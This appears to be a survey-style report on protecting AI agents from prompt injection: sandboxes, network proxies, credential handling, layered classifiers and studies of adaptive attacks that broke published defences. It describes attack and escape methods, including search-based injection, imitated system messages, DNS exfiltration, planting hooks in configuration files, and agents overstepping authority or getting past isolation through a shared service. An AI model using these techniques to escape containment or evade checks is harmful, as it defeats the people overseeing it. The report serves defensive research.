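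Landlock can restrict network ports but not the hosts a process connects to. Most web traffic uses the same port, so a port rule can't separate a code library from an attacker's server. Sandboxes therefore usually send network requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the route in OpenShell, the company's open-source runtime for agents:

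1. The poisoned test tries to connect to the attacker's server.
2. A component in the sandbox intercepts the attempt and identifies the program from the kernel's own records.
3. It forwards the request over a private channel to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
4. The supervisor checks the program, host and port against the policy. The attacker's server isn't listed, so the supervisor refuses. For a listed host, it would add any credentials the policy allows, open the connection and relay the traffic.

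A program can't get around the supervisor by ignoring the proxy settings, because the sandbox has no other route to the network. With Docker, a common system for running containers, OpenShell switches off the container's networking. In a virtual machine, it provides no network device.

### How much the agent shares with the host

Seccomp and Landlock leave the agent sharing a kernel with the rest of the host computer. According to the kernel documentation, "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering reduces the kernel code a program can reach, and sandbox developers have to combine it with other controls. If a system call the filter allows has a serious flaw, an attacker's code could take over the kernel and switch off both. Other designs put more separation between the agent and the host's kernel.

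| Design | What separates the agent from the host | What an attacker's code would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Rules on an ordinary process, such as seccomp and Landlock | A gap in the rules, or the host's kernel |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel, which the container shares |
| User-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor | A program that handles most system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host | That program, and then the host's kernel through the smaller set of calls |
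| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | Usually that kernel, and then the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

More separation usually takes more memory and time. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends restricted processes for coding agents, because developers need quick responses. For riskier work, such as running untrusted code, it recommends small virtual machines. It notes that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. NVIDIA's red team also recommends a separate kernel but doesn't require one.

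Even a strong sandbox won't contain an agent if the developer leaves a way out of it. Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Code that a sandboxed program with access to Docker's control channel effectively has access to the whole computer, because it can act through Docker.

### A policy for a coding agent

A developer who wants an agent to work on a project called "shop" might use a policy like the simplified one below. Its layout loosely follows the files that NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* defines for OpenShell.

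```
files
  read and write    the shop folder
  read only         system programs and libraries
  never write       settings, hooks and extensions, even in the shop folder
  everything else   no access

network
  package library   downloads only, and only by the package installer
  GitHub            read the shop project and comment on it
  everything else   refuse

credentials
  GitHub token      held by the proxy, added only to requests to GitHub
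```

Under this policy, the poisoned test can't read keys in the home folder, change .zshrc or contact the attacker's server.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects them even if the attacker controls everything inside it. Programs in the sandbox receive a placeholder instead of the GitHub token, and the proxy swaps in the real token when a request goes to an approved host. The proxy usually has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

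A hijacked agent can't steal a token it never receives, but it can still send requests that a proxy will authorise with that token, so those requests should be limited too. In the web version of Claude Code, the proxy checks that the agent is sending code only to the project's configured branch, then adds the user's GitHub credentials, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

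### The controls NVIDIA calls mandatory

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory, based on the most serious attacks it has achieved through indirect injection.

The agent must not be able to connect to arbitrary sites, because an attacker could then copy out source code and keys, or open a remote connection and explore the developer's computer. NVIDIA recommends a short list of permitted hosts. It also recommends restricting DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into an address, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the name, as in the ping attack on Claude Code.

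The agent must also not write outside the project folder. Some files elsewhere, such as .zshrc, contain commands that run automatically. Others tell common programs where to send data, so an attacker who edits them can redirect the data. An attacker could also put a malicious program named "python" where the computer looks for the real one. The developer would later run it herself, outside the sandbox and with all her permissions.

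Configuration files need protection everywhere, including inside the project folder, because coding agents often load settings from there. These settings can include hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs at set moments, such as when the user submits a request. They can also include commands that start tool servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent allowed to write anywhere in the project could add a hook that its own software later runs without restrictions. If the developer shares the project, the hook could affect everyone who copies it.

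An agent's instruction files carry a related risk, because an injection saved there can influence every later session. Protecting these files is part of keeping the reference monitor tamper-proof.

NVIDIA would let a user approve some new connections and some writes outside the project, one at a time. It would not let her approve the agent's changes to configuration files, which she would have to edit by hand. An organisation's list of forbidden paths should override anything she approves.

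Blocking reads outside the project is only a recommendation, probably because a stolen key does much less damage if it can't leave the computer. These priorities therefore depend heavily on the network control working.

### Sandboxes that companies have released

#### Claude Code

Anthropic introduced its sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs most commands, but with the sandbox on, it can run them without asking as long as they stay within the permitted folders and hosts. Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The figure measures convenience, and perhaps the attention that people can give to the remaining prompts, but not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

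On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a built-in restriction system, and on Linux it uses a program called bubblewrap. It blocks sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings, hooks and extensions, and a user can't make an exception without turning off file isolation altogether. This closely matches NVIDIA's third requirement.

Anthropic's current documentation also lists some large gaps:

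- The sandbox is off by default. If it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it.
- It covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.
- Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain credentials.
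- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. The user usually has to approve this, but in the mode that skips permission checks the command runs without a prompt.

Administrators can require the sandbox and forbid the retry. They can also run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which puts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary.

#### Microsoft Execution Containers

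In June 2026, Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers write one policy and apply it to several kinds of isolation. One of these, process isolation, limits the files and network domains that generated code can reach. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, already uses it.

Session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. This makes it harder for the agent to imitate the user, and it lets Windows record whether the user or the agent performed an action. The first release supports only sessions without a graphical display. Small virtual machines and Linux containers were planned but not yet available in June.

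#### OpenShell

OpenShell refuses any outgoing connection that the policy doesn't list. It also checks which program is connecting and records a digital fingerprint of that program's file when it first runs. If another file later replaces it, the fingerprints don't match and OpenShell refuses the connection. The agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place, and if the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent.

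An agent may need to connect to a host that its policy doesn't list. OpenShell lets the agent propose a new network rule and uses formal verification to check what the rule would allow. A person has to review certain rules, such as one that would let the agent use credentials on a new host. Progent handles changes to its tool rules in a similar way.

Some of the default settings are much less strict. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that rules about individual web requests start in "audit" mode, which logs violations but lets the requests through. If a developer used the "downloads only" rule from the sample policy and left this setting unchanged, OpenShell would log forbidden uploads without blocking them. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to avoid breaking legitimate work, and switching to enforcement once the logs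 show that the rules are right.

### Whether an injection can bypass the boundary

NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?* (2026) gives OpenShell as the answer. It argues that because Landlock checks file access in the kernel, an injection that changes the agent's instructions cannot change the kernel's rules.

The argument is right about the wording of an attack. Landlock applies the same rules whether a malicious email is persuasive or clumsy, so a developer doesn't need to estimate an attack success rate for it, though she would for a trained model or a classifier.

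An attacker who controls a coding agent can have it run code that looks for a flaw in the kernel. If the attacker escapes from the container by taking over the kernel, they also control the code that enforces Landlock and seccomp. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) claims that escaping from the container can't bypass these two controls. That may be true of an escape that exploits a mistake in the container's setup, but it isn't true in general.

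The rules may also be incomplete. Landlock gained its features gradually, and Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection the installed kernel supports. On an older kernel, a program that follows this advice may run with fewer restrictions than its developer intended. OpenShell won't start without a basic set of Landlock protections. But its additional file policy is "best effort" by default, so it can skip unavailable paths with a high-severity warning. An operator can change this setting so that the sandbox won't start if a path is unavailable.

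Elsewhere, NVIDIA makes the narrower and more defensible claim that model output can't influence enforcement outside the agent's process. Even this claim needs some qualification for network rules, because an agent can propose new rules and a person may approve them.

The table gives a more exact version of the guarantee.

| Resource | What a sandbox can guarantee | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
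| Files | No process in the sandbox opens a file outside the permitted folders | The kernel has no exploitable flaw and applies every rule, and no program outside edits files for the agent |
| Network | No process in the sandbox connects to an unlisted host | Every route passes through the proxy, the proxy checks the true destination, and no permitted service forwards requests elsewhere |
| Credentials | The agent can't read or copy the real token | The token isn't also in a readable file, and the proxy sends it only to the intended service |

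Checking the true destination of network traffic is hard. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. OpenShell normally decrypts web traffic and checks that each request matches the permitted destination. Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that sandboxing left even a successful injection "fully isolated", but its current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary", which fits the evidence better.

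Helper programs are the assumption that is easiest to overlook. Let A be the set of things the policy lets the agent do directly, and let H_i be the set of things that helper i will do at its request. The agent's real reach is then

A ∪ H_1 ∪ H_2 ∪ … ∪ H_n.

A very strict A doesn't help much if one of the helpers has the run of the network.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their isolation through a shared service during internal evaluations, without an injection from an outside attacker. Critics of containment can cite this as evidence that sufficiently capable agents will find a way out of any sandbox. The paper instead attributes the failure to incomplete mediation, meaning that the boundary left some routes unchecked, and argues that the boundary must also cover shared services and indirect access.

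The reply is sound, since one incomplete boundary doesn't show that a complete one is impossible. But almost any escape could count as incomplete mediation after the fact, so the principle is of limited use to someone who has to find every escape route beforehand. The paper accepts that finding them all is difficult, especially when containment relies on large, general-purpose services. A small proxy with few functions is easier to check than a service designed for something else.

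### The semantic gap

A sandbox can work perfectly and still let the assistant pay the wrong plumber. The policy is about payments and emails, but the kernel works with bytes, paths and addresses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. For the plumber's invoice, each possible checkpoint has different information:

| Checkpoint | What it can tell about the payment |
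|---|---|
| Kernel | A process is sending encrypted data over a network connection |
| Proxy | The connection goes to the user's bank |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | The request is for a payment of a certain amount to a certain account |
| Tool-call gateway | The assistant is using its payment tool, with these arguments and perhaps a record of where they came from |

The kernel could block all traffic to the bank, but it can't allow the payment to the plumber and refuse the one to the stranger. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could limit the amount, but neither it nor the kernel has any record of whom the user wanted to pay.

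Ordinary software makes security decisions at several levels. The kernel controls which folders a browser can write to, for example, and the browser controls which websites receive a particular cookie. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level actions, often with no layer in between that can interpret both the request and the actions.

The gap is widest when an agent works inside a website where the user is logged in. Reading, forwarding and deleting email may all use the same permitted connection to the same host. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* therefore allows for human confirmation of sensitive actions in addition to filters on files and network access. Claude Code's screen-control feature runs outside the sandbox, on the user's real desktop, and asks permission for each application. Once the user has approved a browser, that permission covers every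 button the agent might click in it.

The kernel can't detect a harmful answer from a jailbroken chatbot, or a false summary that an agent compromised by prompt injection gives its user. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output and leaves the user to deal with it.

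## The view that several layers should be combined

Most large developers combine these safeguards. They train the model, add classifiers, write fixed rules and isolate the agent, because they expect each layer to fail sometimes and want the others to provide protection when one does. A model that checks actions might detect a payment to the wrong recipient, which a sandbox can't do. If that model approves a harmful command, the sandbox still limits which files the command can reach.

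The other reason to combine layers is that a single layer strict enough to work alone would block too much legitimate work or demand too much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Asking the user about every action is also a problem, since Claude Code users approved 93% of the requests and tended to stop reading them closely.

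### Gemini, layer by layer

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* follows one request through the whole system. A user with a surprising $389 electricity bill asks Gemini to check her email and the utility's website for an explanation. Gemini reads her past bills and writes scripts to compare her hourly use with the peak-price periods. It finds that her heat pump has been starting at about 4 p.m., when electricity costs most.

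| Layer | What it does | Fixed rule or learned judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated virtual machines | Run the browser and the scripts in Google's cloud, away from other systems | Fixed |
| Classifiers before the planner | Scan emails, files and web pages for injections before the planning model receives them | Learned |
| Checks in the model | Look for signs of injection and help Gemini treat documents as information, not instructions | Learned |
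| Outbound link rules | Restrict the addresses that Gemini can open or send data to | Fixed |
| Policy Guardian | Checks commands, scripts and file edits before they run | Fixed for routine steps, learned for ambiguous or risky ones |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares each consequential action on a website or connected tool with the user's request and the steps so far, and asks her to confirm high-impact ones | Learned, judging by Google's description |
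| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at a sign-in page | A person acts |

The link rules exist because, in Google's words, "no detector catches every injection attempt". If a fake promotional email causes Gemini to put the user's details into a web address, the rules can block that address even if both learned checks missed the email.

Even without an attacker, an agent may respond to a failed step by trying an unsafe shortcut, such as a command that affects far more files than the task requires. Policy Guardian can block the command, ask the user about it, or send the planner feedback so that it tries something safer. The Action Safety Agent keeps checking even when the user has chosen "Always allow" for a tool.

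Not all of Google's seven layers apply to every attack. If Gemini were paying the plumber through the bank's website, the virtual machine and the command checks wouldn't affect which account received the money, and the link rules would presumably allow the bank. That leaves four layers: the two checks for injections, the Action Safety Agent and the user. Google says it tests the layers together by planting injections in documents, emails and web pages, but its description doesn't include miss rates or false-alarm rates.

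### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code combines permission rules, an optional sandbox and auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most requests for the user's approval. Each proposed action goes through up to three steps:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with any narrow permissions the user has set. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because dangerous commands could use them to skip the classifier.
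2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, since the developer can review them later.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged ones.

A separate probe scans the results of tool calls for injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds one. The classifier itself receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the tool results or the agent's explanations of what it is doing. Instructions in a malicious file therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't argue for a bad decision. But the classifier also can't tell where a value came from, so it couldn't check which email had supplied the plumber's account number.

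Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its authority, and on 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. An added check therefore makes a system stricter only if it can block an action by itself.

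Even with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. Anthropic therefore lets Claude try another approach after a block, and brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But a hijacked agent gets the same extra attempts. With a 5.7% miss rate, three independent attempts at data theft would have a 16% chance of at least one success.

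The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, reports much worse results from a stress test. The test used four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches and restarting services, and varied how clear and how risky the requests were. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, so the fixed rules must have let some of the other harmful actions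 through without a classifier check. According to besthub.dev, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from a different kind of sample.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the decision with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode had allowed. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

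Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The extra layer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where auto-review, a similar mode in Codex, reduced attack success from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had originally targeted an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how either mode would handle attacks designed to defeat it.

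Some controls that sound absolute still depend on a learned classifier. Auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. But the classifier still has to recognise that an action breaks the rule. Anthropic accepts that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

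### OpenAI's position

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI concedes that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares the problem to online scams. The post describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against its Atlas browser. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but while doing so, the agent reads a malicious email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

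OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. It also advises people to use the agent without logging in to their accounts when the task allows, and to read confirmation requests carefully. Atlas also has a Watch Mode, which is meant to keep the user aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). Gemini goes further at sign-in pages by having the user take over the browser.

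In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI argues that filtering inputs isn't enough. A well-written injection resembles a plausible business email, so detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do so. One such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do, as with the cap on its refund clerk.

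One such limit is Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says that in most of the cases it knows about, the model's training stops the attack before Safe Url is needed.

The guidance doesn't replace that training. A day earlier, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) had described teaching models to prioritise trusted instructions as "a key part of safe deployment".

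### What another layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. The usual argument is a multiplication. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share of attacks that pass all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If layers are independent, an attack that passes one is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next. But some attacks are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose 5% of attacks always pass all three layers, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss just over 5%, roughly 50 times the 0.1% expected if they were fully independent.

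For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the second term disappears, and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct combined rate. When ρ is 1 and the miss rates are equal, the second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

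Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. Yang then paired one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that search for dangerous patterns in a command. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions. The judge and the rules both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

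Using judges from different companies made no clear difference. Yang also added a fourth layer, either another judge or the rules, to each possible set of three judges. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of the actions that the other three had missed, and the rules caught between 17 and 28. These figures count an action sent to a human reviewer as a miss. If that counts as a catch, the rules' advantage shrinks from 86 against 22 in total to 31 against 21.

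This is good evidence for mixing rules with models, but the rules missed 52.9% of unfamiliar actions involving cloud services, compared with about 6% in the two sets that their developers had used to improve them. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but couldn't prove that they were independent. Yang also didn't test an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The rules search only for known dangers, whereas a cap on refunds works even against attacks that nobody anticipated.

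Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well a stack of seven safeguards around a small, older model stopped jailbreaks. The strongest safeguard, a guard model, let 3% of attacks through by itself. All seven together let 2% through, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the stack refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, while the guard model alone refused 26%. Some of these refusals came from interactions between the layers, since the stack refused 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone.

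The researchers also tested the other six safeguards together, without the guard model. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time, more than the 47% expected from testing each one separately. The combination still did better than the strongest of the six, which let 65% of attacks through on its own. Developers therefore need to test the assembled system, as Google says it does.

### Attacks on a model and its guard together

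An attacker can look for an attack that passes every layer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites *PRP* (2024) for the finding that attacks optimised separately against each component can be combined to get past both a model and its guard.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The strongest existing attack it tried never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests, while one designed to defeat the whole pipeline succeeded on 71% of them. Another version, prepared without access to the target pipeline, succeeded on 33%. The classifiers' thresholds were already set to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is much stricter than most products could tolerate.

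### Whether stacked checks give false assurance

Critics of layering worry that a long list of safeguards looks stronger than it is. If most of them are language models that judge similar text, one attack may defeat several of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that attackers can exploit gaps in the reasoning of a second model used as the final check.

Anthropic says auto mode's probe and classifier "compound", so that getting past both is significantly harder than getting past either one. The classifier never receives the text that misled the agent, which is a good reason to expect some benefit from combining them. But Anthropic's figures don't include how often an injection passes both, which is the number needed to test the claim.

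Defenders of layering reply that fixed rules limit how much damage a successful attack can do, while learned checks reduce how often attacks succeed. Suppose a company's payment assistants receive 10,000 prompt-injection emails a year, each aimed at a different customer with $20,000 in the bank. The table shows the expected total loss with and without a bank rule that limits each customer's loss to $500.

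| | Three independent learned layers, 0.1% of attacks succeed | Layers with shared weaknesses, 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200,000 | $10 million |
| $500 limit | $5,000 | $250,000 |

If the company wrongly assumed independence, its losses are 50 times higher than expected in either row. The limit still guarantees that no customer loses more than $500, whatever the learned layers miss. The learned layers are also worth having, because without them all 10,000 attacks might succeed and cost $5 million even with the limit.

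This reply works for prompt injection because a bank can cap a payment. A harmful answer has no equivalent of the $500 limit, so defense against jailbreaks depends much more on how often the learned layers fail on the same attack.

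## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts to them

Most of the best results for fixed rules, including Progent's 1.0% on AgentDojo and the zero for FIDES, come from tests with static attacks. Trained models and guard models once had similar results, but many of those got much worse when researchers designed attacks against the defences. People who favour out-of-band defences expect them to hold up longer, because rewording an email doesn't change a rule. Narisetty and colleagues found this plausible, but pointed out in June 2026 that nobody had yet attacked these defences as systematically as the in-band ones.

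A little notation shows why the two kinds might differ. Let x be the attacker's text, M(x) the action the model takes after reading it, and a the harmful action the attacker wants. Against a guard model, the attacker needs a text for which

M(x) = a, and the guard passes x.

Both conditions depend on x, so the attacker can keep rewording until both are true. Against a fixed policy P, which allows the set of actions A(P), the attacker needs

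M(x) = a, and a ∈ A(P).

The second condition doesn't contain x, so no wording will help the attacker if the policy forbids the action. The attacker has to find either a different harmful action that the policy allows or a fault in the software that enforces the policy.

The argument fails if the attacker's text x can influence the policy P. In Progent, a language model revises the policy while the agent works, so the attacker's text may affect some of the rules.

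### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The paper is on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference.

They took their standard from computer security, where people assume that an attacker knows a system's design and has plenty of computing power. By this standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours isn't robust, even if no casual attacker would go to the trouble.

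The twelve defences are all in-band and fall into four types. Three change the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the outside content) and RPO (a prompt optimised against jailbreaks). Three train the model: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign against injections. Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, use a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

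Every attack followed the same loop:

1. The attacker proposes one or more texts.
2. The attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results.
3. The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. The attacker uses what they have learned to write the next batch.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One used the model's gradients, and they found it unreliable. Another used reinforcement learning. Its attacking model had five tries in each session and 32 sessions per case, and it improved from one session to the next.

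The third was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries per case. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, instead of only recording success or failure, so that the search could build on the better attempts before any had succeeded. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

#### Results by type

Prompting defences made almost no difference. The search attack got past spotlighting and prompt sandwiching more than 95% of the time, often by presenting the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Reinforcement learning attacks got past RPO, the jailbreak defence, 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks did so 96% of the time.

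Defences trained into the model did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, on a standard set of harmful requests, and against StruQ, mostly by imitating a system message. The search raised attack success against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo from the reported 2% to 96%.

Three of the four filters failed at least 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many real notes. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

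The hidden tests failed once the attacker could guess or learn what they were. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. When the attacker's search was given a full description of MELON, it found texts that triggered the malicious action only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

The table shows the search results on AgentDojo for two of the agents' underlying models.

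| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
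| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks. It also added few queries to a successful search, which typically needed 46 with PIGuard and 13 with no defence.

GPT-5 Mini's results show how badly a static test can mislead. The static attack never worked on the model, with or without a defence, so a researcher who used it to test a useless defence would have reported a perfect score. Yet the search succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time. GPT-5 Mini still resisted the search better than Gemini in every row. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken it too, but they didn't test this.

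#### What the human result means

People and the search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% figure combines the results of all participants. Three of them tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most single attempts failed. MELON made successful attempts much rarer but did not prevent them. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before it acts, 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without it.

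Other comparisons from the contest are hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with it off. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. More likely, the two groups of submissions came from people with different skills, and each defence faced only one combination of task and attack.

#### What the study didn't test

The training methods in the study mostly learned from attacks that their developers had prepared in advance. Research on image classifiers suggests that training works better when an attacker keeps adapting to the model as it learns. OpenAI's IH-Challenge and GPT-Red train models this way, but the study tested neither. The evidence on jailbreaks is also narrow, since only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, targeted them. The study didn't include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers,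 which have done much better against adaptive human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and two similar defences, which is the most important omission here. They did so because these defences fix the plan before reading outside content, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They warned that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, and suggested testing them on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

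Both sides can therefore cite the same paper. One side argues that a defence that makes the attack impossible by design has already passed, while the other argues that it has passed only on the tasks where nothing could have gone wrong.

### More attacks on StruQ and SecAlign

Two other groups had already broken StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had tested them with optimised attacks. Narisetty and colleagues summarise both results. Jia and colleagues adapted a gradient-based attack to each defence and tried it on two benchmarks. Its success rate against StruQ was nearly 100% on one benchmark and between 80% and 100% on the other, while against SecAlign it was 88% and 46% respectively. Pandya and colleagues exploited the models' architecture in *May I have your Attention?* and reached success rates of up to 85% to 95% against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, on prompts they hadn't used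 to develop the attack.

The optimised attacks in SecAlign's own tests had rarely succeeded. A defence can therefore fail even after its developers have tested it with automated attacks, if they used a general attack method without adapting it to the defence.

Gradient attacks need access to a model's parameters. Anyone can download the open models in these tests, but outsiders don't have the parameters of Claude or GPT. Keeping parameters private protects a commercial model less than it might seem to, because the search that defeated Meta SecAlign used the system's responses instead of gradients.

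### Current models over fifteen rounds

Newer models resist injections much better, so it is reasonable to ask whether adaptive attacks still matter for them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after seeing each response. The defending model treats every round as a new conversation.

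Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest 15-round rate, at 8.3%, and GPT-5.4 had 11.1%.

Some of that increase may come from repetition alone. If every round independently had a 1.4% chance of success, 15 rounds would give

1 − (1 − 0.014)^15 ≈ 19%.

A 0.6% chance of success per round would give a total of about 9% over 15 rounds. Per-round chances like this are close to the first-round rates, so the totals don't show how much the attackers gained by learning from the responses. Comparing the totals with results from 15 independent attempts would show that gain.

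Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. The defending models had different weaknesses. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4, although the two had similar overall rates. A developer who picks a model by its average attack success rate could end up with the weaker one for a particular job.

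These rates are far below those of 2025, which were 90% or more. They come from a small set of scenarios in which the models relied on their own judgement, with no fixed rules around them.

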